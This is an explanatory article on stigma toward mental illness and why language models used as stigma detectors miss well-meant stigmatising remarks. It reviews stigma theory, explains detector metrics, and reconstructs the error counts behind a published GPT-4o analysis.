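# Why language models miss well-meant stigmatising language about mental illness

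## What is stigma toward mental illness, and how can kind words carry it?

Stigma toward mental illness means devaluing people because they have, or once had, a psychiatric condition. It can be openly hostile, but it can also be expressed in polite, sincere words. Researchers who use large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) to look for stigma in interviews, news and online posts have found the polite kind hard to detect.

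Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What is Stigma Attributed to?*, had a chatbot interview 684 people about Avery, a fictional character with depression. When the chatbot asked one participant whether Avery's condition reflected personal weakness, the participant answered that mental issues "are never a personal weakness" and added that "you can prove you're strong by taking control of it." The annotators labelled the exchange stigmatising. The second statement sounds encouraging, but it undermines the first by implying that a person who is still ill has yet to prove their strength, which makes the illness a test of character. It also assumes that the person is able to take control. The label may not rest on that statement alone, since the annotators judged whole exchanges and the participant had earlier agreed that Avery's situation was "partially" Avery's own doing.

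### The components of stigma

In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001) say that stigma exists when labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occur together in a situation where one side has power over the other. Much later work starts from this definition.

Labelling means that people pick out a difference and name it. Link and Phelan prefer "label" to "mark" or "attribute" because other people attach a label, whereas a mark sounds like something the person simply has. Stereotyping ties the label to bad traits. Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment in which Link and colleagues presented a person to some respondents as a former mental patient and to others as a former back-pain patient, and also asked how dangerous mental patients are in general. Respondents' answers strongly predicted how much they rejected the person described as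 a former mental patient, but did not predict rejection of the former back-pain patient.

Separation divides "us" from "them". Grammar sometimes shows this division, as when we say a person has cancer or the flu but "is" a schizophrenic. People can maintain the division even while disapproving of stigma. Walsh and Foster (2024), in *Understanding the public stigma of mental illness*, studied news reports, focus groups and interviews about sharing a home with someone thought to be mentally ill. Participants were familiar with psychological distress and could give modern explanations for it, but they still mostly spoke of mental illness as a permanent and abnormal kind of personhood. Walsh and Foster also cite an ethnographic study of families who took in lodgers with a mental illness. The families kept separate eating utensils even though they were in regular contact with psychiatric professionals.

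Status loss is the component of stigma most relevant to kind words. Link and Phelan draw on experiments with small groups of strangers, in which men and white participants tended to end up with more influence even when gender and race had nothing to do with the task. This ranking didn't require insults. It arose from details such as who spoke up, who nodded and who interrupted, and participants would have struggled to name one event that produced it. Gently patronising remarks can lower a person's status in the same way, each having a small effect.

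Discrimination is easier to see. *Prejudice, Social Distance, and Familiarity with Mental Illness* (Corrigan, Edwards and colleagues, 2001) cites studies which found that the public is less likely to hire people with a psychiatric label, lease them apartments or mix with them freely. The remaining condition for stigma is power. Patients on a psychiatric ward may label some of the staff "pill pushers", stereotype them as cold and separate themselves by avoiding them. But the staff do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients cannot take away their jobs or homes.

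This definition describes a social process, so it is hard to apply to a single sentence. A sentence can label people, stereotype them, set them apart and lower their standing. But discrimination and power usually depend on who is speaking to whom and what the speaker can do, which a reader who has only the text must guess. Pescosolido and Martin (2015) add in *The Stigma Complex* that every component runs along a continuum from mild to harsh. A kindly remark could fall at the mild end, but the continuum gives no rule for where stigma begins.

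Researchers also classify stigma by where it occurs. Public stigma is other people's negative beliefs, feelings and behaviour toward those with a mental illness. Self-stigma occurs when people with a mental illness apply those beliefs to themselves; Corrigan (2008), in *Toolkit for Evaluating Programs Meant to Erase the Stigma of Mental Illness*, gives the examples "I am not worthy!" and "I am not able". Structural stigma occurs in laws, policies and institutions, such as when a feared illness receives less research money than others. Associative stigma, which Pescosolido and Martin list under its older name, courtesy stigma, affects relatives and others connected with the person.

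One text can contain several kinds of stigma. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) judged 87 of 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts stigmatising. They found public stigma in 62 of the 87, self-stigma in 24, structural stigma in 6 and associative stigma in 1. Remarks like the one about Avery are public stigma.

### The attribution model

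Link and Phelan say what stigma consists of. The psychologist Patrick Corrigan's attribution model tries to say how one person comes to act on it. It borrows from Bernard Weiner's theory that people look for the cause of a misfortune and respond according to whether the sufferer could have controlled it. The chain has four links:

1. An observer settles on a cause for the illness, which may be one the person could control (drug use, say) or one the person could not (a head injury).
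2. From the cause the observer infers how responsible the person is.
3. Responsibility brings anger; lack of responsibility brings pity.
4. Anger leads to withholding help, avoiding the person or supporting coercion and segregation. Pity leads to helping.

Corrigan and colleagues tested the chain in *An attribution model of public discrimination towards persons with mental illness* (2003), with 518 community college students who answered questions about short invented cases. The data fitted the chain but also showed a path to rejection that did not pass through responsibility. Believing that the person was dangerous led to rejection, largely by raising fear, and fear was an especially strong predictor of support for forced treatment. An earlier article from the same group, *Familiarity With and Social Distance From People Who Have Serious Mental Illness*, describes the same path, in which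 people who believe that those with mental illness are dangerous come to fear them and so avoid them.

The Attribution Questionnaire, or AQ-27, accompanies the model. It describes Harry, a single man of 30 with schizophrenia who sometimes hears voices, lives alone, works as a clerk at a large law firm and has been in hospital six times. Respondents then rate 27 statements and questions from 1 to 9. These produce nine scores, with three items for each: blame, anger, pity, help, dangerousness, fear, avoidance, segregation and coercion. In one coercion item, respondents rate whether they would require Harry to take his medication if they were in charge of his treatment. The scorer reverses the avoidance answers because those items measure willingness to hire Harry, rent to him or share a car pool with him. The questionnaire is still used widely enough that Thirkettle, Oduola and colleagues (2025)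 could devote a whole paper to its translations, *A systematic review of studies using translated versions of the Attribution Questionnaire*.

The pity score has a weakness as a measure of stigma in kind words. Corrigan defines pity as "sympathy because people are overcome by their illness", but the score adds up how much pity, sympathy and concern the respondent would feel. Someone who worries about Harry as they would about any friend in trouble can score the same as someone who thinks he is helpless. The help score has a similar weakness, since it measures whether a respondent would help Harry but not whether he had asked for help.

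Removing blame may also do limited good. Walsh and Foster report that education campaigns that attribute mental illness to genes or brain chemistry are associated with a greater wish for social distance, probably in part because a genetic cause makes the illness look permanent. This suggests that responsibility is not the root of the trouble, since people can consider someone blameless and still see that person as one of "them".

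### Benevolence and pity

Other research traditions treat kindness itself as a possible concern. In the early 1960s Jacob Cohen and Elmer Struening built a survey of opinions about mental illness with separate scales for authoritarianism and benevolence. Authoritarianism is the view that people with a mental illness are inferior and need firm handling, and benevolence is the view that they need looking after, much as children do. Taylor and Dear included both scales in a 1981 survey of community attitudes. Their benevolence items cover topics such as tolerance and public spending on care, and researchers usually treat a high score as favourable, so even researchers in this tradition have never quite settled whether benevolence is a good attitude to hold.

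A study of teenagers' views of classmates with Tourette's syndrome, *I'm not being rude, I'd want somebody normal*, criticises the teenagers' kindness as "benevolence stigma". They pitied people with Tourette's as fragile and powerless, and responded with a kindness like that of parents toward children. Tourette's is a neurological condition, so the finding applies to depression or schizophrenia only by analogy. But the introduction to *The Effects of Immersive Virtual Reality in Reducing Public Stigma*, a trial with university students in Hong Kong, links the belief that people with mental illness are childlike to support for coercive treatment. If that link holds, benevolent attitudes, like authoritarian ones, can lead people to want someone else to make decisions for those with mental illness.

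The stereotype content model, from the social psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, explains why pity might do harm as well as good. It holds that people judge any social group by its warmth (whether it means well) and its competence (whether it can carry out its intentions). As Görzig and Ryan (2022) describe in *The different faces of mental illness stigma*, people admire groups that seem warm and competent, envy those that seem cold and competent, and feel contempt for those that seem cold and incompetent. They pity groups that seem warm but incompetent, such as old or disabled people. An extension of the model uses each emotion to predict behaviour. It predicts that people will help and protect a pitied group because it seems warm, but also ignore, exclude or demean it because it seems incompetent.

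Whether people with a mental illness are pitied depends on the illness. Earlier studies fairly consistently found that people with Alzheimer's disease are seen as warm but incompetent, and people with schizophrenia as cold and incompetent, which is why Görzig and Ryan chose those two illnesses for their experiment. They compared both with "the average mentally healthy individual" and found that the patterns of stereotype, emotion and behaviour differed. However, they had only 20 respondents per group and asked how society sees these people, not how the respondents themselves see them.

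Depression, Avery's illness, is harder to place. Allstadt Torras, Scheel and Dorrough (2023), in *The stereotype content model and mental disorders*, asked 297 people in Germany to rate one of eight disorders on scales from 1 to 5. People with depression received 3.37 for warmth, the highest of the eight, and 2.85 for competence, just under the midpoint. A preliminary French study, *Social perceptions and the stigmatization towards fifteen mental illnesses in France*, places depression in the group rated low on both warmth and competence. "Warm but incompetent" therefore cannot describe how the public sees mental illness in general. It seems more useful for describing what a particular remark implies about the person.

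In both the attribution model and the stereotype content model, pity makes people help, but the models differ on its other effects. *Individuals with Mental Illness and Stigma Reduction*, a survey of college students in Iran, found that those who felt more pity were also more willing to help. It also notes that most earlier studies conclude that pity lowers patients' self-esteem and sense of empowerment. These findings are compatible because the attribution researchers mostly measured whether people help, while the critics of benevolence ask how the help affects the recipient's standing.

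The disagreement matters for language models because researchers have to base their labels on one theory or another. Meng and colleagues adapted the AQ-27 and count a lack of pity as stigma, defining their "pity" label as "being unsympathetic toward people with mental illness". Baes and colleagues count pity itself as stigma, and their "pity/condescension" label covers talk of a person as helpless, childlike or inferior. A sentence such as "poor thing, she can't be expected to cope" fits that label but has no obvious place in Meng and colleagues' scheme. Yet patronising talk was among the six patterns that Meng and colleagues later found in a model's errors.

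### How researchers score a detector

To use a language model as a detector, researchers write a prompt containing an instruction, the permitted labels and the text to judge. They may add definitions, worked examples or the whole codebook of definitions, keywords and decision rules that the human annotators followed. The model answers with a label. Meng and colleagues offered eight labels (seven kinds of stigma and "non-stigmatizing"), while Baes and colleagues offered only yes or no in their main task. The researchers then compare the model's answers with the annotators' labels, which they treat as correct.

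One run by Baes and colleagues can serve as the example. They gave their 470 texts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model from the company Anthropic, with a one-sentence version of Link and Phelan's definition that left out the condition about power. The results were these:

| | Annotators: stigmatising | Annotators: non-stigmatising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 47 | 102 (false alarms) | 149 |
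| Model passes | 40 (misses) | 281 | 321 |
| Total | 87 | 383 | 470 |

A miss is a text that the annotators labelled stigmatising but the model did not flag. A false alarm is a text that the model flagged although the annotators had not labelled it stigmatising. Recall, which falls with every miss, is the share of stigmatising texts that the model flags, here 47 of 87, or 54 per cent. Precision, which falls with every false alarm, is the share of flagged texts that the annotators labelled stigmatising, here 47 of 149, or 32 per cent. A detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers often report F1, which combines the two (twice their product, divided by their sum) and stays low if either one is low. Here F1 is 0.40. Flagging all 470 texts would have scored 0.31.

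Accuracy, the share of texts on which the model and annotators agree, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. The model agreed with the annotators on 328 texts, or 70 per cent. A program that labelled every text as not stigmatising would have agreed on 81 per cent while detecting no stigma.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by accounting for the agreement expected by chance. The model flagged 31.7 per cent of the texts and the annotators flagged 18.5 per cent. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag a text with probability 0.317 × 0.185 and both would pass it with probability 0.683 × 0.815, so they would agree on 61.5 per cent of texts by chance. They actually agreed on 69.8 per cent. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is 8.3 out of 38.5, or about 0.21. The program that passes everything gets zero. Researchers also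 use kappa to measure agreement between people, and Meng and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.71 with each other.

With more than two labels, researchers must also choose how to average the scores. Meng and colleagues report macro averages, calculating precision, recall and F1 for each label separately and then taking the mean. Every label counts equally, so the 42 interview snippets labelled "pity" in their collection together weigh as much as the 2,232 non-stigmatising ones.

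## Which stigmatising remarks did models fail to flag, and how was that found?

Meng and colleagues describe the six patterns in a short passage near the end of their paper. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had labelled 137 test snippets differently from the annotators, and the researchers read all of them to look for recurring wording. The conclusions this supports depend on the chatbot's questions, the annotators' definition of stigma and how much of their codebook GPT-4o was given.

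### The interviews

The researchers recruited participants through the online research platforms Prolific and Qualtrics. Participants had to be at least 21, speak English as their first language and show no pressing mental-health problem on a screening questionnaire. Most of those who described their background lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or South Africa, and 58 per cent had a close friend or family member who had experienced mental illness.

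The chatbot, called Nova, talked with each person for about 20 minutes. After small talk about films and hobbies, it told Avery's story a sentence at a time. Avery loses their temper at a company gathering and runs out, falls behind at work, gives up online courses, neglects the housework and feels that strangers judge them harshly. The story leaves out self-harm, suicide, and Avery's age and gender.

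Nova then asked seven questions in random order, each adapted from the AQ-27 and aimed at one kind of stigma. The researchers reduced the AQ-27's nine scores to seven by merging fear with dangerousness and coercion with segregation. The last column below shows how many snippets received each label.

| Label | What Nova asked | Snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Is Avery's situation mainly a result of Avery's own actions? | 394 |
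| Social distance | Would you be comfortable with Avery as a tenant? | 379 |
| Anger | Would you feel angry if Avery yelled at someone at a party? | 298 |
| Helping | Would you help Avery with tasks such as work projects? | 158 |
| Pity | Would you feel concern and sympathy for Avery? | 42 |
| Coercive segregation | As a neighbour, would you think it better to separate Avery from the neighbourhood and have them treated in hospital? | 271 |
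| Fear | Would you feel frightened or threatened when travelling with Avery? | 367 |
| Non-stigmatising | (any of the seven) | 2,232 |

If a first answer was shorter than 25 characters, Nova asked for the reason. If the answer was still short, Nova usually asked what in Avery's story had prompted it. About 85 per cent of the snippets contain at least one such follow-up. Some follow-ups invited negative views quite directly, as when Nova asked people who were reluctant to rent to Avery what bad consequences they foresaw.

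Nova also responded approvingly to whatever the participant said, then gave a two-sided opinion. On the tenancy question, it said it was open to renting Avery a room but worried about cleanliness. The researchers wanted people to speak openly without being swayed either way, but a chatbot that expresses doubts may also make it easier for people to express their own at the next question.

The answers were mostly civil and heavily hedged. Even the stigmatising ones scored lower on an automatic toxicity measure than three existing collections of harmful language.

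### What the annotators counted as stigma

Two research assistants, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, read each snippet and chose a single label for it, with guidance from a mental-health specialist. They excluded answers that were too short to judge, irrelevant or apparently written by an AI. About 86 per cent of the original material remained.

Their codebook set a low threshold. If a participant made one stigmatising statement and one kind statement, the snippet counted as stigmatising. Offering guidance instead of direct help, or offering help on conditions, counted as withholding help. Feeling extra cautious around people with a mental illness counted as fear. Suggesting that they need medication or treatment, "with or without obtaining consent", counted as coercive segregation. That rule also mentions disregard for the person's preference, so it is unclear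 how much ordinary advice it covers.

One participant's answer to the tenancy question shows where this threshold lies. The participant would "have to think more about it" if they were sharing a home with Avery, but would rent to Avery as a landlord, because people having a hard time still deserve housing. The annotators labelled the answer as social distance, presumably because of the hesitation about sharing. Meng and colleagues open their paper with this exchange and show GPT-4o failing to identify the stigma in it. But the question they gave the model in this illustration was less clear than the one in the main experiment. It asked whether the participant "being interviewed" is "stigmatized", which a model could take to mean that the participant is the victim.

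### Models and prompts

The researchers set aside 60 per cent of the snippets for training, 20 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent, or 829 snippets, for the test. They tested GPT-4o, two Llama models from Meta (one with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and one with 70 billion) and two models from the French company Mistral, called Mistral Nemo and Mixtral 8×7B. These are all models of about 2024. Each received three versions of the prompt:

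- The zero-shot prompt asked the model to act as a competent annotator and gave it a clinical summary of Avery's condition, the snippet and the names of the eight labels, with no definitions.
- The one-shot prompt added one worked example for each label, so it contained eight examples in all.
- The full-codebook prompt added the definitions, keywords and numbered rules to those examples.

The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, by training it further on the labelled training snippets, so it needed no written instructions. They ran GPT-4o once because of the cost and averaged three runs for everything else.

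| Model | F1, zero-shot | F1, one-shot | F1, full codebook | Accuracy, full codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.456 | 0.576 | 0.757 | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.449 | 0.545 | 0.752 | 84.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.238 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 70.8% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.318 | 0.429 | 0.584 | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.307 | 0.383 | 0.521 | 47.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | – | – | 0.755 | 88.5% |

The RoBERTa row differs from the one in the paper, which gives an impossible F1 of 0.885. F1 for a label is never higher than the average of its precision and recall, so the macro F1 cannot exceed the average of macro precision (0.747) and macro recall (0.766). The last three numbers in the paper's row seem to be in the wrong order, and the label-by-label results in the appendix give the values shown here.

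With those values, RoBERTa was the most accurate model in the study. Its macro F1 is the same as GPT-4o's only because it identified none of the eight "pity" snippets in the test, which lowers its average across labels. Over the other seven labels, RoBERTa's average F1 is about 0.86 and GPT-4o's is about 0.81. RoBERTa, a small, old model trained on some 2,500 labelled snippets, therefore reproduced the annotators' judgements better than GPT-4o, a large model that was given the annotators' instructions.

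At least one cause of the low zero-shot scores has little to do with subtle language. The prompt doesn't explain that "Stigmatizing (pity)" means a lack of pity, or that "Stigmatizing (helping)" means a refusal to help. According to counts worked out from the appendix, GPT-4o gave the pity label to about 75 test snippets, of which the annotators had given it to 2. It gave the helping label to 96, and the annotators agreed on 12. The model probably read the label names literally fairly often and applied them to people who did feel pity or offer help.

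An earlier paper from the same group, *Exploring the Potential of Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Qualitative Analysis* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of which parts of the codebook matter. It seems to use largely the same interviews, since the label counts are almost identical. The researchers added the parts of the codebook one at a time to an older GPT-4 model's prompt. With label names alone, the model's agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.39. It rose to 0.52 after they added Avery's story, then to 0.73 with the rules, and finally to 0.76 with keywords and an example. Most of the improvement came from the story and the rules, and the rules are where the annotators had written down their own conventions, such as treating conditional help as a refusal.

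Coercive segregation was an exception. The older model did best on it with the label name alone (0.58) and worse once it had the story and the rules (0.49). This label also accounted for many of GPT-4o's errors.

More recent tests don't suggest that the difficulty has gone away, at least for open models. In *SDARE-Bench*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open models could detect many kinds of stigma in AI-written messages that had passed five harmful-content filters. The models were right on an average of 69 per cent of the single-speaker messages, with a range from 49 to 89 per cent.

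### The six patterns

For the error analysis, Meng and colleagues took GPT-4o with the full codebook, one of their best set-ups. They describe three patterns in the wording of the misclassified snippets and three in their meaning:

- **Distancing language:** the speaker voices a negative view through other people, such as neighbours.
- **Misused psychiatric terms:** the speaker uses a clinical word such as "paranoid" without any medical basis.
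- **Coercive phrasing:** the speaker words advice as an order, for example by saying what the person "definitely" needs.
- **Differential support:** the speaker promises extra caution or special treatment, which places the person as fragile or inferior.
- **Patronising talk:** the speaker treats the person as someone to be taught or managed.
- **Minimisation:** the speaker plays down how serious the illness is or how hard it is to overcome.

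The paper gives a quotation for each pattern but no counts, so readers can't tell whether distancing language appeared in three of the errors or thirty, or how many errors fitted none of the patterns. The researchers also don't report how often the same patterns occur in the snippets that GPT-4o labelled correctly. Without that comparison, a pattern could be common among the errors simply because it is common in the interviews.

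The misclassified snippets don't seem to differ from the correctly classified ones in broad content. In a plot of the snippets by similarity of meaning, based on embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text), the misclassified snippets were scattered among the correctly classified ones. The plot is too coarse to rule out a difference in phrasing.

GPT-4o also had instructions that bear on most of the patterns. The rule about extra caution covers much of differential support, and the rule about needing treatment covers some coercive phrasing. Another rule, for the helping label, describes something close to distancing language. It concerns people who say they are willing to help but understand that others may not be. A complete lack of instruction therefore cannot explain why the model missed such remarks. It might have missed some because the rules are tied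 to particular labels. The rule about caution applies "when discussing 'fear'", and a model may not apply it to an answer about renting a flat.

Most of the patterns had also appeared earlier, in the 2024 study. The researchers tried 23 prompts on the older GPT-4 model and picked out the messages for which no prompt produced the annotators' label. There were 273 of these among 4,145 messages, and coercive segregation accounted for 88 of them. In most of the 273, the annotators had labelled the message as stigmatising and the model consistently had not.

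Three members of the team then reviewed the 273 cases. They attributed 41 to model error and 51 to annotator error. For the other 181, they judged that neither label was right and that the scheme needed new categories. The ones they added included differential support, paternalism, condescension and minimisation. They also noticed that the model took phrases like "someone else might think" literally and had trouble telling "need" from a suggestion. These observations seem to be the origin of the categories "distancing language" and "coercive phrasing".

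Five of the six quotations that illustrate the patterns in the 2025 paper already appear in the 2024 paper, some of them lightly reworded. Only the quotation for misused psychiatric terms is new. The researchers therefore probably had most of the categories in mind before they examined GPT-4o's 137 errors, and found further cases of them. That is a legitimate approach, and a pattern is more interesting if it recurs with a newer model. But it makes the lack of counts a bigger problem, because people tend to find some of what they are already looking for.

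The 2024 study also casts doubt on whether these remarks should be called the model's mistakes. For two thirds of the hardest cases, the researchers decided that the annotators' label was also wrong, usually because the labelling scheme had no category for the kind of stigma they now saw. When they added the new categories to the prompt and reran the model on the same messages, its agreement with the human labels improved only modestly, from zero (they had selected messages on which the two disagreed) to a kappa of 0.23.

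### What the 137 errors were

Because there are eight labels, a "misclassified" snippet may be a miss, a false alarm, or a stigmatising snippet given the wrong type, such as anger where the annotators chose fear. Meng and colleagues do not say how many of the 137 are of each kind. The counts in the rest of this section do not appear in the paper but are reconstructed from the precision, recall and accuracy that its appendix gives for each label.

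Coercive segregation can serve as the example. GPT-4o's recall on this label was 0.922 and its precision 0.608.

1. The number found and the number of cases must both be whole numbers. The recall figures for all the models fit a total of 64 cases, and 59 out of 64 is 0.922. GPT-4o therefore found 59 and did not find 5.
2. The precision fits 59 out of 97, so GPT-4o used the label 97 times, 38 of them wrongly.
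3. That makes 43 errors on this label. Out of 829 snippets, 43 errors mean an accuracy of 94.8 per cent, which is the figure in the appendix.

The same steps for every label give this table:

| Label | Cases in test | Found | Not found | Wrongly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 84 | 57 | 27 | 6 |
| Social distance | 82 | 72 | 10 | 9 |
| Anger | 60 | 48 | 12 | 7 |
| Helping | 32 | 31 | 1 | 19 |
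| Pity | 8 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Coercive segregation | 64 | 59 | 5 | 38 |
| Fear | 58 | 47 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 388 | 318 | 70 | 97 |

The last two totals add up to 167, which is 30 more than the 137 errors in the paper. A snippet given the wrong type of stigma counts twice, once as not found under its own label and once as wrongly assigned under another. So 30 snippets got the wrong type, which leaves 40 misses (70 minus 30) and 67 false alarms (97 minus 30). The counts also reproduce GPT-4o's published F1 of 0.757, so they should be very close to the real ones.

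Given the codebook, GPT-4o labelled about 40 of the 388 stigmatising snippets as harmless (one in ten) and flagged about 67 of the 441 harmless ones (roughly one in seven). Almost half of its errors were the opposite of the kind the six patterns are meant to explain.

The patterns that the paper presents as stigma models fail to detect must therefore rest on fairly few remarks. If each of the 40 misses showed exactly one pattern, there would be fewer than seven misses per pattern on average. The study is good evidence that a capable model can miss remarks of these kinds even when given the annotators' own rules, but it provides no estimate of how often a model misses each kind.

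In the label table, responsibility accounts for 27 of the 70 snippets that GPT-4o did not label correctly, far more than any other type. The model failed to recognise it in about a third of the snippets that expressed it. Yet blame is not one of the six patterns. The nearest is minimisation, since saying that Avery could recover by wanting to also implies that Avery is responsible for still being ill.

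The wrongly assigned labels are concentrated in coercive segregation, and the prompt is a plausible cause. GPT-4o assigned this label wrongly once when given only label names, 67 times when given the examples, and 38 times when given the full codebook. The researchers' example of coercive segregation is a participant who would not advise hospital unless Avery were a danger to someone, and who would rather start with talking therapy. Elsewhere, the paper presents a very similar answer, in which Avery could see a medical professional but hospital "seems extreme", as a good example of a non-stigmatising reply. It is hard to see how a person or a model could learn the boundary from these two answers.

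The reconstruction also works for the other prompts and models. The figures for the Llama and Mistral models are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

| Model and prompt | Misses (of 388) | Wrong type | False alarms (of 441) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 119 | 98 | 133 | 350 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 24 | 61 | 279 | 364 |
| GPT-4o, full codebook | 40 | 30 | 67 | 137 |
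| Llama-3.3-70B, full codebook | 72 | 24 | 31 | 127 |
| Mistral Nemo, full codebook | 27 | 39 | 176 | 242 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, full codebook | 122 | 48 | 75 | 245 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full codebook | 7 | 66 | 365 | 438 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 36 | 21 | 38 | 95 |

The first three rows show GPT-4o's results on the same snippets. With only the label names, it missed 119 stigmatising remarks. With eight examples, it missed only 24, but it also flagged 279 of the harmless answers, well over half. The examples are mild (the one for fear is a participant who isn't frightened and who warns against patronising Avery), which may have led the model to treat almost any reservation as stigmatising. Adding the definitions and rules removed three quarters of those false alarms, but the model then missed 16 more stigmatising remarks.

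Compared with the zero-shot prompt, the codebook roughly halved GPT-4o's false positives, from 133 to 67, and cut its misses by two thirds. Meng and colleagues, however, interpret the codebook results as better detection but more false positives, because recall with the codebook (0.801) was higher than precision (0.742).

Among the other models, Llama-3.1-8B missed the fewest, about 7 of the 388, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 83 per cent of the harmless answers. Llama-3.3-70B, with the same codebook, missed 72 and raised only 31 false alarms. If the researchers had read that model's errors instead of GPT-4o's, they would have had almost twice as many missed remarks and might have produced a different list.

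## How do indirect speech and loosely used psychiatric words carry stigma?

Distancing language and misused psychiatric terms can both convey stigma that the speaker doesn't literally state. Someone who says that the neighbours would mind hasn't stated their own view, and someone who calls the weather schizophrenic hasn't said anything about a person with schizophrenia. To label either remark stigmatising, an annotator or a model has to infer something that isn't in the words, and published annotation rules differ on how much inference they allow.

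### Whose opinion is it?

Meng and colleagues give an example of distancing language in which someone says that "Neighbors may find it hard to understand Avery's outbursts and strange behavior" if they don't know Avery well. They interpret this as the speaker's own view, presented as the neighbours'. The speaker could also be reporting that people in general are often uneasy around behaviour they don't understand, or predicting how Avery's neighbours will react, as a practical concern.

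The condition at the end favours these more innocent readings. If the difficulty disappears once people know Avery, the speaker seems to be blaming it on the neighbours' ignorance. But the word "strange" is a problem on any reading, because the speaker uses it to describe the behaviour that the neighbours may struggle to understand. Avery's story includes an outburst but never describes Avery's behaviour as strange. An annotator could label the remark stigmatising because of this adjective, without deciding whose opinion the rest expresses.

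The remark appears to answer Nova's question about whether the participant, as Avery's neighbour, would prefer Avery to be in hospital. Someone asked about their own reaction who talks about "neighbours" instead may well be avoiding the question. However, in the longer version of the answer in the paper's appendix, the participant adds "I think you jumped a step" and suggests that Avery could talk to someone regularly before hospital becomes necessary. The participant is therefore giving their own opinion about hospital, and disagreeing with what Nova proposed, though they may still be hiding some discomfort about living next door to Avery.

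The longer version also contains other grounds for a stigma label. The participant recommends treatment, which the codebook can count as coercive segregation, and talks as if hospital might become necessary later. The paper doesn't give the annotators' label for this answer or the wording of Nova's question, and it attributes the sentence to participant 388 in the main text but participant 189 in the appendix. So it's hard to tell whether the distancing contributed to the label.

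### Why surveys ask about other people

Talk about others can arguably be treated as evidence about the speaker, because survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. Questions about stigma are especially prone to this bias because few people like to admit that they would turn away a tenant with depression. *Creating a hierarchy of mental health stigma*, which compared attitudes to different diagnoses, used an anonymous online survey to try to limit the bias. The researchers also measured each respondent's general tendency to give self-flattering answers and adjusted the results for it. They concede that such precautions sometimes fail.

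Another precaution is indirect questioning, in which the researcher asks what most people, or a typical colleague, would think or do. Respondents lose nothing by answering frankly. Since they rarely know what most people think, they are likely to draw on their own attitudes, so the researcher can treat their answers as partial evidence of what they believe. Meng and colleagues set their questions inside Avery's story to reduce the same bias, although they still asked participants what they personally would do or feel.

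If this reasoning is sound, the remark about the neighbours is weak evidence about the person who made it. Indirect questions are meant to improve estimates for a whole sample, in which some respondents project their own views and others guess honestly. The answers don't show which any one respondent is doing, and a detector has to label one remark at a time.

Stigma researchers also use questions about other people to measure perceived stigma, the prejudice that respondents think exists around them. *Stigma in response to mental disorders*, a comparison of Australia and Japan, measured personal stigma with nine statements about a man called John, such as that his problem "is not a real medical illness". It then measured perceived stigma with essentially the same statements in the form "most people believe that...". *Perceived and Personal Mental Health Stigma*, a study of Latino and African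 American college students, likewise pairs what "most people" would do with what "I" would do. On these scales, expecting prejudice from others does not raise a person's score for their own prejudice.

The difference matters most when the speaker has a mental illness. *We Matter*, a 2025 pilot study of stories about mental illness among Asian, Pacific Islander and Desi Americans, uses a perceived-stigma scale that includes the statement that most people regard entering a psychiatric hospital as "a sign of a personal failure". Earlier research had linked scores on this scale to demoralisation among people with a psychiatric label. Someone who has been in hospital and agrees with the statement is probably describing what they expect to face. Similarly, if Avery's sister said that the neighbours might find Avery hard to understand, most listeners would hear worry. Many of Meng and colleagues'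 participants were close to someone who had been mentally ill, so they may have seen some of the reactions they described.

If a respondent says "I wouldn't mind, but most people would", we can't tell from that answer alone whether they are more tolerant than average and realistic about everyone else, or share the common view but want to seem more tolerant.

### What the cited research on distancing measured

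Meng and colleagues cite a psychology article, *A linguistic signature of psychological distancing in emotion regulation* (Nook, Schleider and Somerville, 2017), for the term "distancing language". In the study, participants wrote down their thoughts while looking at unpleasant images. When they tried to control their emotional response, their language became more distant socially and in time than when they simply looked. Signs of such distance include using "I" less often and using fewer present-tense verbs. The participants whose language shifted most were also the most successful at regulating their feelings.

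A second experiment tested the reverse effect. Participants wrote about unpleasant images in deliberately close or distant language, and the distant language reduced their negative feelings, whether the distance was physical, social or temporal. Adopting one kind of distance also tended to produce others. For example, people who avoided the present tense might also say "I" less.

Neither experiment concerned stigma or people concealing an opinion. The same group later returned to the experiments' subject in *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures* (Nook, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which describes psychological distancing as seeing a situation as further away in perspective, space or time in order to change how one feels.

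The article therefore supports the idea that shifts in wording can reflect a speaker's state of mind, but not the claim that speakers use other people's perspectives to disguise stigma. If anything, it suggests that someone who has just heard about a person screaming at a party, and is then asked to imagine living next door to them, may move away from "I" because the subject is uncomfortable. Nobody measured the participants' emotions during the interviews, so this is also a guess. But because discomfort could also explain the shift, counting pronouns would be a poor way to find hidden prejudice.

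### What a detector would have to infer

To label the remark about the neighbours, a model has to decide who holds the negative attitude, whether the speaker shares or accepts it, and what the speaker wants to happen. The last may be the most useful, because speakers often state it. If the participant had added "so someone should explain things to them," the burden would fall on the neighbours, whereas "so Avery might be happier living somewhere else" would put it on Avery.

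This is a reason to count some distancing language as stigma even when the speaker is sincere. A landlord who turns Avery away because the other tenants would complain may have no prejudice, but in Link and Phelan's terms the landlord has still discriminated against Avery. The participant doesn't go this far. They predict a reaction and then recommend something milder than the question proposed.

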